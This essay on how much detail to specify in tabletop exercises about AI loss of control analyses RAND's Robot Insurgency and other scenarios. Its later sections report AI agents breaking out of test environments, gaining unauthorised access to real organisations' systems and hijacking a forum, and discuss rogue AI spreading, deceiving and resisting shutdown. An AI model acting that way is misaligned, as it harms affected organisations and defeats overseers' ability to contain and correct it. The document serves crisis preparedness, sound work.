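# How much detail tabletop exercises on AI loss of control should specify

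## What these exercises are and what they can specify

Governments, research institutes and AI companies rehearse crises in which an AI system acts outside human control. They usually do this through tabletop exercises, which are guided discussions of an invented crisis that unfolds in steps. A dozen or so people sit in a room and discuss how to respond at each step, usually in assigned roles. They don't operate or switch off any real equipment.

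The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, ran one such exercise four times in 2025. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first heard about a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had caused it, and that these agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. The designers had to decide beforehand to keep the agents' motive hidden throughout, how far the agents would get in a week, and how much the players would hear about ways to stop them.

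Those decisions affect the results. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. It attributes this to how far the agents had spread in the scenario, which the designers had chosen. A finding like this may reflect what experienced officials know about the weakness of their own defences, or it may be a design artefact, meaning a finding that comes from the exercise's scenario or rules rather than from the players' reasoning about the world. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, so it matters how much the designers fix before play. The facts, timeline, options, rules and roles they fix make up the exercise's specification.

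### Loss of control, tabletop exercises and wargames

Loss of control here means a situation in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for cases where oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found no consensus. Some authors mean an AI more intelligent than people, while others mean only a sufficiently capable one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that people might regain control, whereas the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, describes a loss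 with no clear way back. A US Senate bill uses a much broader definition, which includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

An exercise designer has to decide whether control can be regained. If it can't, the players have no way to contain the system, and the session becomes a discussion of damage and survival. If it can, the players will probably spend most of the session on containment. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, including human extinction. The bounded case suits a crisis-response exercise best, because deviation gives a cabinet little to do and a cabinet may not survive strict loss of control.

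A wargame is an exercise in which players' decisions change what happens next, usually against opponents. The British military's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command likewise says in *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024) that events and players' decisions affect each other. According to NATO's wargaming handbook, a wargame needs players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback to the players on the effects of their decisions. Some, but not all, tabletop exercises meet NATO's standard.

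Usage in the field is looser than this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) sorts games mainly by length. "Decision games" last an hour or two. A facilitator reads out a prompt and asks people what they would do and why, and their answers often don't affect the story. Tabletop exercises take longer, and full-scale wargames run for days after months of preparation. RAND calls its two-hour sessions tabletop exercises, but under this scheme they are close to decision games, because the designers wrote the second turn before anyone had played the first.

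### The parts of an exercise

The scenario is the invented situation, including what has happened, where, and what the players know when they start. Injects are new information that players receive during the exercise, such as an intelligence report or news of a second attack, and they can change the subject of the whole discussion. The exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. It then added signs of foreign interference, weak points in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI able to match people at any intellectual task). These additions turned a question about a laboratory accident into one that was partly about a rival power.

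Each player's role determines whose interests they represent. In the Institute's exercise, some players represented the CIA or the State Department and others represented China. A role brief tells a player, in writing or aloud, whom they represent, what they want and what they know. The facilitator runs the session.

Adjudication is the procedure for deciding what a player's action achieves. If the players order a group of data centres to shut down, for example, adjudication determines whether the operators comply and whether the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the outcome. In free adjudication, the adjudicator, who is often also the facilitator, relies on judgement alone. In semi-rigid adjudication, there are rules, but the adjudicator may overrule them. An exercise can also do without adjudication, in which case the players recommend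 a shutdown and never find out whether it worked.

After play, participants hold a debrief to examine what they did and why. RAND's facilitator asked players at the end of the second turn to look back at their first responses, and in some sessions also to work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. Unfortunately, the debrief is easy to cut when time runs short. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a policy centre at Stanford University, argue that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can show why and how an outcome came about. If they are right, the players' reasons matter more than the ending they reached, and the debrief is the natural place to collect them.

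### Six kinds of detail

A designer who asks "how detailed should this be?" is asking several questions at once. At least six things can be more or less specified:

- facts about the AI, such as what it can do, where it is running, what it is after, how fast it spreads and whether anyone can shut it down;
- facts about the world, including the year, who governs, how the United States and China are getting on, and the damage so far;
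- the timeline, meaning the number of turns, the story time between them, and the events that will happen whatever the players do;
- the options, which may be a fixed menu, a few suggestions from imaginary staff, or a blank page;
- the rules for outcomes, from a full rulebook to none;
- the role briefs, from a job title on a card to several pages of aims, powers and secrets.

An older planning tradition bundles some of these together. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Situation Manual* (2020), a fill-in template for American emergency exercises, has spaces for the type and length of the exercise, the limits of play, the capabilities under test, the objectives, the scenario and the "threat or hazard". Its sample hazards are a hurricane and a radiological release. One line is enough for a hurricane because participants know roughly how hurricanes behave. For an AI that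 has escaped control, the same line would have to cover most of what experts disagree about.

An exercise can be detailed in one respect and open in another. Andrew Reddie, a wargaming researcher, gives an example in lecture slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict. The slides list design choices: the number of players, the type of map, whether to use real countries, how complex to make the game, and who gets to play. They then describe SIGNAL, a three-player game whose states are called Orange, Purple and Green. Its world has very little detail, but its rules are strict. Every round has set phases of signalling, action and upkeep, each signal and action has a cost, and players win by meeting defined economic and security conditions. RAND's exercise was nearly the opposite. It had real government departments, a named city and a death count, but it ran as a facilitated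 conversation instead of following a rulebook.

The six choices depend on one another. According to a guide to adjudication at opanalytics.ca, a game about short-term combat can safely ignore resupply and replacements, but a game that covers several days needs rules for them. Similarly, an AI crisis scenario that covers six hours would not need to specify whether hospitals can work for a month without their networks. Role briefs can also serve as rules. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, describes role-playing games in which each player receives a document of objectives, capabilities and red lines, and notes that the capabilities supply most of the rules about what a player may do. A designer may therefore think the rules are open when the briefs already restrict what players can do.

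Players fill in whatever the designers leave out. For the wider world, RAND set a default that the realities of the current year still held unless the scenario said otherwise. This saves a great deal of writing, and it works because officials share a fair amount of knowledge about the current year. They have much less shared knowledge of what goals a runaway AI would pursue or how it would hide. If players are told nothing about this, each has to supply a theory, and those theories may differ.

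Filling the gap also has drawbacks. If the briefing says that the AI doubles its copies every six hours, that figure may influence later estimates of how long the government has to act, even if the designers largely made it up. This is anchoring, in which the first number or story people encounter influences their later judgements even when it carries no evidence. Designers can also over-script the exercise by fixing so much of the course of events that the players' decisions cannot change it.

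### What an exercise is for

In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, Bartels advised sponsors to settle a game's purpose first. Bartels argued that good designers emphasise the actors, background and decision rules that bear on the problem and remove the rest, so that extraneous detail does not overwhelm the players. Broad questions tend to yield topics for later study, and focused ones more specific hypotheses. Anyone who wants a numerical answer should probably use another method.

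NATO divides wargames by purpose into learning and analytical ones, while a Lawfare article lists teaching, exploration and analysis as uses. The most useful scheme for deciding how much detail to specify is one that Bartels published in 2020 for games that inform policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise its four types as system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. The amount of detail each type needs is partly inferred, based on the type's aim and what designers of defence and policy games have learned from experience rather than on trials with AI exercises.

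System exploration draws out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. It suits a group that wants to find problems nobody has foreseen. If the designers fix the AI's goals, speed and weak points in advance, the experts can only comment on the designers' model. The designers therefore probably need to leave those facts open, while specifying enough that everyone is discussing the same emergency.

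Games of alternative conditions compare decisions made in different circumstances. Some groups might hear that the AI can be shut down, and others that it cannot. Almost everything else needs to be the same for every group, down to the wording of the injects, because any other difference could explain why their decisions differ. RAND's team made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between sessions to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are sensible in an exploratory game but would make a comparison harder to interpret.

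Innovation games are meant to find options that break with current practice, and a fixed menu of actions makes those options harder to find. But a single short game with no set structure is unlikely to produce much either. The standard example of success is the series of games at the US Naval War College between the world wars, which influenced the tactics of the Pacific campaign. Bartels attributes such results to many runs over years or decades, with changes to the setup, roles and rules, and with staff who did research between games. Each game could be quite tightly specified because the variety came from changes across the series.

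In an evaluation game, someone judges the players' actions against a standard of what they ought to have done. This is the type of game for testing a plan, and it needs both that standard and a definite crisis of the kind the plan is meant for. For loss of control, the standard is harder to define than the crisis. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A designer who wants to test whether officials escalate in time must first decide what "in time" means, and a poor score might then reflect that decision more than the officials' performance.

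Many AI exercises are also meant to teach or persuade, purposes that fall outside the four types. Teaching can call for very different amounts of detail. Bartels describes classroom "mini-games" of ten to fifteen minutes, with one decision and a short list of choices, which work well for teaching a concept the teacher already understands. Open role-playing suits experienced people who can learn from each other, but they may come away firmly convinced of something false. Either way, the hope is that a person or an institution will use what they learned in a later real decision, which is known as transfer.

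The aim of persuading players can conflict with the aim of discovering what might happen. The stated purposes of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, are to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, three of whom designed the game and ran its sessions, acknowledge that the facilitators push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. That is tolerable in a lesson, but it weakens the case for treating disasters in the game as evidence about how likely disasters are.

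### Who runs them

Most of the organisers in 2025 and 2026 have been research groups, with officials or other specialists taking part. RAND's players included current staff from the departments of State, the Treasury and Commerce, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held its session at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington in April 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also runs an exercise. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues urged AI developers to write procedures for escalating an incident and to rehearse them regularly.

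Some developers do hold exercises, though less is public about them. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October 2026) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. They expected the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

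Curi does not say whether the sessions have roles, turns or adjudication, so they may not be tabletop exercises in the sense used here. Loss of control is also only one possible trigger. The disaster might begin with a swarm of rogue agents that breaks out of a company's internal test environment, or with a criminal who finds a new use for a public model. The planners were more definite about the political response, assuming that Democrats would come out of the November midterm elections stronger and move fast to shut AI down. The planning concentrated on educating members of Congress.

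## What a loss-of-control scenario fixes and what it leaves open

RAND's four sessions used a scenario titled Robot Insurgency. It makes a good first case because RAND published the scenario outline, the make-up of each group and the findings together in October 2025, so a reader can trace many of the findings back to something the designers wrote.

### Robot Insurgency, piece by piece

The sessions required no preparation, and the facilitator chaired them in the role of National Security Advisor. The cyberattack in turn 1 hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power supplies. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks worldwide. Turn 2 named the AI agents as the attackers.

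Fifty people took part, according to Smith and colleagues' participant table. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group were all officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The "participants" whose views appear in the findings are therefore sometimes people who have sat in such meetings and sometimes people who study them.

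The table below sorts the scenario by what the designers settled and what they left to the players.

| Part of the scenario | Fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agents can attack vehicles, robots, water and power, and can take over factories | Their limits and weak points |
| Goals | Nothing | The motive, in both turns |
| Cause | AI agents acted on their own (turn 2) | Who made or owned them, and whether it began as an accident |
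| Spread | Worldwide within about a week | Which systems are infected or most at risk |
| Visibility | The attack is obvious at once, and its author becomes certain in turn 2 | Whether more attacks are coming |
| Stopping it | Nothing explicit | Whether a shutdown is possible, and of what |
| Communication | The AI is silent | How anyone might reach it |
| The wider world | Much like today's, 12 to 18 months on | How the public reacts, and what emergency measures cost |

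### Which findings came from the scenario

A rough way to test whether a finding is an artefact of the exercise's design is to ask whether it would still have appeared if the designers had filled in a missing detail differently.

RAND's main finding is that the players' responses depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. But the players were not told who had attacked, and they had to decide in turn 1 how to respond without knowing. Almost any group in that position will want to know who did it, so the conclusion that attribution is a key need comes close to restating the set-up.

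Turn 2 offers a partial check because the players learned that AI agents were responsible. All four groups then called for international cooperation, China included, and looked for ways to attack the agents. This suggests that attribution influenced their responses. But the briefing that identified the attacker also made the global crisis much worse, which might have pushed the players towards cooperation anyway.

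In two other exercises in the same RAND series, players asked for the capabilities whose absence had caused their trouble in the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached it already. The players found that they had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and wanted a government that could do so. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus and the pandemic that followed. Those players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

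The players' judgement that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible has the same weakness, because it depended on how widely the designers had chosen to spread the agents. If the briefing had confined the agents to two data centres, the players would hardly have been so pessimistic. Their judgement still shows that people who know the government's tools doubt those tools will work if agents get this far before anyone identifies them. Somani and colleagues reach a similar view by argument, warning that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Neither source shows how likely an AI is to get that far.

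Several of the recommendations also rest on that one invented fact. In one session, players reasoned that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need secure channels. All four groups assumed that critical infrastructure was probably in bad condition, perhaps beyond easy recovery, and asked for backup systems. Because the players inferred these needs from the stated spread, the recommendations are not separate findings that support one another.

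The finding that the candidate responses exclude one another holds up better. Whoever the attacker turned out to be, the United States would find it very hard to mobilise against China around Taiwan while seeking deep cooperation with China against a runaway AI. The conflict does depend on China being a plausible suspect, but a scenario needs little added detail to make it one. Planners can also use the finding to work out which early moves would rule out other responses. The players made a start on this by listing steps that would make sense in every case, including stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, and the isolation of data centres that might be compromised.

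The gaps in the players' knowledge are also evidence. All four groups doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machinery. They had no clear idea which infrastructure to disconnect first and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Since the scenario required them to assume a world like today's, they were describing the real government as they understood it. It would help to know how far the officials and the junior analysts agreed on this, but the published findings don't separate their views.

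The format also affects the results. RAND set out to learn which capabilities and plans players wished they had, and its note-takers included wishes that the discussion only implied. Almost any crisis will produce a long list under those conditions, so the recurrence of a wish across scenarios is better evidence than the length of the list.

Smith and colleagues propose a better test for future runs, in which players could attribute the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If groups that know who the attacker is still disagree about what to do, the disagreement has another cause, perhaps how far they trust China or how well they think a shutdown would work.

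### A misuse scenario for comparison

In 2026 RAND Europe used the same two-turn method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting an invented AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In turn 2 a competing open-weight model appeared, which anyone could download and run. It had equivalent abilities and few safety constraints.

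This is misuse, because people are directing the AI and nobody has lost control in the sense used here. The players also knew from the start which model was involved and, broadly, who was abusing it, so attribution is not among the main issues that Shamir and colleagues list. The officials argued about when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and whether to act against a company that the state had funded. The second question arose only because the designers gave the state a stake in the developer.

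Turn 2 removed most of the government's leverage by introducing an open-weight rival to FlowGPT. In turn 1 the players could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In turn 2 they could do that and still face the same attacks from a model that nobody could recall. If the exercise had stopped after turn 1, some officials might have concluded that firmness with one company was enough, and the designers used turn 2 to rule that out. Open-weight models are a real difficulty, so the lesson is fair, but the officials' conclusion that such models are hard to govern is not independent evidence that they are.

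When the scenario changed, players still asked for governments to have more technical understanding of AI. The European officials wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks because they had to rely on the developer's own account. The Robot Insurgency players had asked for rapid analysis of AI models, and the Two Moonshots players for a government that understands frontier AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be, because the exercises share a format and a parent organisation, and each put the government at an information disadvantage. The request is still better supported than the demand for attribution, which depended on a plot in which the attacker was unknown.

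### Seven facts about the AI

Much of Robot Insurgency could appear in any cyberattack exercise. Seven variables are specific to loss of control: the AI's capability, its goals, the cause of the incident, how far the AI has spread, how visible it is, whether people can stop it, and whether it communicates. Experts disagree about most of these, so a designer who fixes one takes a side, often in a debate the players don't know about.

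Published scenarios offer limited help. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the implications of advanced AI and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described their outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its economic cost. Four of those 12 ended in human extinction, so they are of little use to a cabinet rehearsing its response.

Capability is the most disputed assumption in a scenario. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which combination or level of abilities would enable loss of control. Some think that AI will never develop these abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A scenario in which agents seize factories assumes that both positions are wrong, and a player who holds one of them may spend the session objecting to the premise. Assumptions about capability also go out of date quickly.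 In February 2026, the report judged that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratory settings. By the end of July, Anthropic was reporting that its models had broken into real organisations' computers. A sensible designer would state which generation of models the scenario assumes and recheck that assumption shortly before play.

It is easy to confuse the AI's goals with the cause of the incident. An AI might undermine control because someone instructed it to, because training gave it a goal its developers never intended, or because it is pursuing an ordinary task too single-mindedly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers scenarios from the accidental to the intentional, including people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. RAND did not specify the AI's motive, and its players responded by asking for research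 into the psychology of rogue AI. That request is reasonable, but it is also another that follows directly from what the scenario left out.

Specifying the cause of an incident can largely determine the response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops installed beforehand, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. They work because the trouble ends once the systems are disconnected from each other. An adversary adapts, so Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation, from closer monitoring and targeted isolation up to cutting off power and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. Whether the briefing says "attack"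 or "malfunction" may therefore decide which of these responses the players choose. Since real responders might not know which kind of incident they face, there is a good case for leaving the cause in doubt for at least part of the session.

Spread and visibility matter together, because an AI that has spread widely without anyone noticing is a different problem from one that everybody is watching. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale of warning levels, on which level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. At level 5 the control mechanisms have failed and few ways remain to contain the harm. Robot Insurgency seems to begin at about level 4 and end at level 5. Its players never had to decide whether a few odd events justified an expensive precaution,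 which may well be the harder decision and is probably the one officials will face first.

Definitions of loss of control still differ on whether people can regain control. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report includes scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", whereas the Singapore Consensus keeps the older wording, "no clear path to regaining control". Gruetzemacher bases a scheme on the difference between costly and impossible, in which scenarios of the first kind need a response plan and those of the second need investment beforehand to prevent them. A crisis-response exercise should therefore use a scenario in which regaining control is costly but possible. The designers can let the players discover how costly it would be, but the facilitator needs to know.

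Communication gets the least attention of the seven. RAND's agents were silent, which ruled out bargaining, threats and lies. This simplified the session considerably, since nobody had to write the AI's lines or play its part. But it also gave players little chance to deal with deception or persuasion, both of which the International AI Safety Report lists among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. If the AI could talk, players would have to decide whether to believe it, and their decisions would depend heavily on how well its messages were written.

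A designer can write several scenarios instead of choosing one value for each variable. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a library of scenarios for government planning. For each type of threat, they pick three yes-or-no variables and collect a scenario for every combination, which gives eight. For loss of control, the variables are whether the AI is concentrated in a few places or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. No selection of scenarios is neutral, and the library is meant to make the bias visible. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios once used by the US emergency agency FEMA concerned terrorism, and the list of needs derived from them was also skewed towards terrorism. Britain, by contrast, focused on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and did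 not anticipate the symptomless transmission of COVID-19.

Mengesha and colleagues tried out the method on 13 of 65 government capabilities. Scenarios of the same type differed about as much as scenarios of different types. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no realistic substitute. The team assigned the ratings itself, with at most two per capability, so the numbers are only illustrative. If the pattern holds, planners can infer little about what a government would need from the label "loss of control", and much more from the values of the variables. RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times, so a large organiser can manage eight two-hour sessions. A ministry with one free afternoon would find it easier to write down which combination it has chosen and which it has left out.

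### Facts from the incidents of 2026

Designers can now base parts of a scenario on real incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three that the company found while reviewing records of its own tests. In each, a Claude model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic also mentions that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Sceptical players will find a break-in that the developer has admitted to harder to dismiss as science fiction than an imaginary one.

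These accounts are most useful for specifying the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in the three cases to a misconfiguration inside another firm's test environment. It contrasts them with a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. A scenario writer therefore has two documented ways to begin, with a set-up mistake or with access granted on purpose. In all of these cases the models were intentionally running without the usual cyber safeguards, so a scenario about a product on public sale would need a different opening.

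Even so, the agreement about the cause lasted only until September, when Anthropic published a longer assessment. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the company now judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* presents this as a contradiction of the July explanation. A writer who had fixed the cause in August as a simple set-up error would have had to revise the briefing. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation that will run for at least eight weeks. Establishing what had happened took weeks even though the developer had its own records and no emergency to manage. Robot Insurgency allowed one week for a confirmed attribution during a global crisis,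 which looks optimistic, though it may be achievable for a different sort of incident.

The incidents also give realistic figures for how much a developer can see. Anthropic's first automated search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it rated two further incidents "critical", though it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). There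 is therefore good precedent for a scenario in which the developer learns of the problem late and the government later still.

Company accounts cover only what a company has found and chosen to publish. The public learned from Reuters, not OpenAI, that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing test transcripts, so they are little evidence of how an AI behaves while people are trying to shut it down. Designers still have to invent the details of worldwide spread, resistance to a determined response and what an AI might say to a government, and they should tell players which details are invented.

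### One scenario at three lengths

The amount of detail in a scenario changes what participants discuss. In an invented example, the shortest version is one sentence: "An AI agent is running on computers in several countries, and the company that built it cannot switch it off."

A one-line scenario like this is enough for a useful hour of discussion. Mengesha and colleagues make the point with a similar case, a model that has copied itself to rented computers. Officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, whom to consult, and what legal powers they would need. The scenario also brings out players' assumptions. One player will picture a malfunctioning program and another a hostile intelligence, and a good facilitator will ask both of them why. But the players can't use it to choose between shutting down now and waiting, because they know nothing about the harm either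 would do. Eventually someone will ask how many computers are involved, and the facilitator will have to make up a number, which may differ from one session to the next.

The one-page version might run like this:

> It is March 2027. A company was testing an AI agent that repairs faults in computer networks. A mistake in the set-up left the agent connected to the internet, and for 19 days it has been working on other people's systems. The company found out only when it reviewed its records. The agent is now running at 40 data centres in six countries. Nobody has died, but two hospital groups have each lost their booking systems for a day. Operators at five sites have shut the agent down, but at two of them it was running again the next day. The agent has not answered any message. The company believes the agent is still trying to do its repair job. A university laboratory that has seen some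 of the records believes it is now trying to keep itself running. The company has asked the government for help and wants nobody to go public before Friday.

The set-up error and the late discovery come from the real incidents, and the rest is invented. Players can now ask whether to believe the company or the laboratory, whether to keep quiet until Friday, and whether to approach the other five governments before acting. The page specifies the spread and the AI's silence. It leaves the AI's goal open by including two experts who disagree, which reflects the state of knowledge better than picking one of them would. In Gruetzemacher's terms, the company's reading points towards circuit-breakers and the laboratory's towards escalation, so the players must choose a response before they know which kind of incident they face.

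Small changes to a scenario this short matter a good deal. If all five shutdowns had held, the obvious plan would be to repeat them at the other 35 sites, and the players would soon move on to hospitals and the press. If all five had failed, they would be discussing power cuts within minutes. A careful designer would try both versions on colleagues before settling on two failures out of five, and would mention the choice when reporting the results.

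The full dossier runs to perhaps 30 pages. It lists all 40 sites, with each site's operator, the other services that depend on it, and the time needed to close and restart it. It also includes the records of the five shutdowns, both expert assessments, a summary of the law in each country, a message from an allied government, and an estimate that losses so far total $900 million. By comparison, Stix and colleagues set the threshold for a national-level event at about $1.4 billion, which they got by adjusting a figure from an American risk assessment for inflation. The facilitator also has a sealed sheet showing which of the two experts is right.

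With these details, players can ask which site to close first, whether closing it would also stop a port, whether the order would be lawful there, and whether the operators could act at all 40 sites in the same hour. This is the version to use for testing an existing plan, because it can show specific ways the plan would fail. For example, a rule against escalating below $1.4 billion in losses would leave the government waiting while the losses grew.

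The dossier closes off other questions. Few players will wonder whether the AI is really behind the trouble after receiving a 30-page dossier that identifies it as the cause. They may also work out from the shutdown records that the agent comes back 40 per cent of the time, and plan around a figure that the designers made up. Experiments would have to show how much the added detail changes decisions, but it does make the exercise harder to run. RAND chose a two-hour session with no preparation so that it could reach many different groups. Nobody can absorb 30 pages at the start of such a session, so the organisers have to send the dossier days earlier, to people who will read it.

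## How added detail changes the decisions players make

Researchers could test the effect of detail directly by giving some groups a bare loss-of-control scenario and others a full dossier, then comparing their decisions. The closest experiments come from political science, where researchers have varied the detail in short written scenarios and shown them to thousands of people. Those people answered alone and online, so applying the results to a room of officials requires some interpretation.

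### What extra context did in survey experiments

In a survey experiment, each respondent reads a short invented scenario, called a vignette, and answers questions about it. The researchers change one fact between versions and assign the versions at random, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from that change.

In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated three well-known experiments of this kind and varied three more things. The first, situational hypotheticality, is whether the researchers present the situation as invented or real. The second, actor identity, is whether the countries or politicians are real, made up or unnamed. The third, contextual detail, is the amount of background around the key fact.

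| Experiment | Respondents | Key fact | Detail varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration reform | 4,039 | Which party's politician backed the reform | A famous, obscure or invented politician | Famous names had a stronger effect |
| Trade deal | 4,491 | Whether the US or its partner gained more jobs | No extra context, "filler" or "charged" context | Charged context weakened the effect, and filler made no significant difference |
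| Nuclear strike | 4,462 | Whether a conventional strike was as likely to succeed as a nuclear one | Long or shortened text, and four ways of identifying the country | Long text weakened the effect, and the country made no significant difference |

Calling the situation hypothetical changed none of the three results.

The nuclear experiment most resembles a crisis exercise. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was within two weeks of building a nuclear bomb and that the United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance was 90 per cent in one version and 45 per cent in the other. Either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The long text added a named general, a quoted weapons expert and an account of smugglers caught carrying equipment out of Russia.

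People were more willing to choose the nuclear strike when the conventional one was likely to fail, but the long text weakened this effect. Brutger and colleagues measured the change with a model of this form:

support = a + b × (key fact) + c × (extra context) + d × (key fact × extra context)

The key fact has an effect of b in the short version and b + d in the long one. Suppose poor odds for a conventional strike raised support for a nuclear strike by 20 points among readers of the short version and by 12 points among readers of the long one. Then b is 20 and d is −8. In the real experiments, the extra context reduced the effect of the key fact but did not reverse it.

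The kind of context may matter as well as the amount. In the trade experiment, the filler described a commission of officials that would explain the new policy to businesses. The charged context included trade deficit figures and a warning that some companies might find it harder to compete. Only the charged context had a significant effect on its own, and the two together fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p < .08). These results suggest that charged context does more than filler, but a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other don't establish it.

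Brutger and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to memory, because respondents who read more context were worse at recalling the key fact afterwards. In the nuclear experiment this happened even though everyone also received a small table showing the chances of success. The effect may also be smaller because people with more information have more to weigh. For an exercise designer, the briefing is bad if players forget that a shutdown has already failed twice, but it has worked if they remember this and decide that the hospitals matter more.

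The surveys, which ran in 2019 and 2020, also included four other experiments. *Abstraction in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports all seven and reaches much the same conclusions. Extra context weakened effects, and the actors' fame mattered only in certain situations.

### From a questionnaire to a room of officials

The finding about hypothetical situations probably applies best to tabletop exercises. Players know that the crisis is invented, and organisers sometimes worry that players therefore take it less seriously. The surveys give no reason to disguise the fiction with mock news bulletins presented as real.

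The finding about memory should partly carry over to exercises. A survey respondent reads the text once, alone, and nobody repeats the important sentence. In an exercise, the facilitator can put the key fact on a screen, players can look it up, and at least one of a dozen players will usually remember it. But players also talk to each other, so a confident player who has misread the document can mislead the whole group. The risk is greatest when players get a long document and little time.

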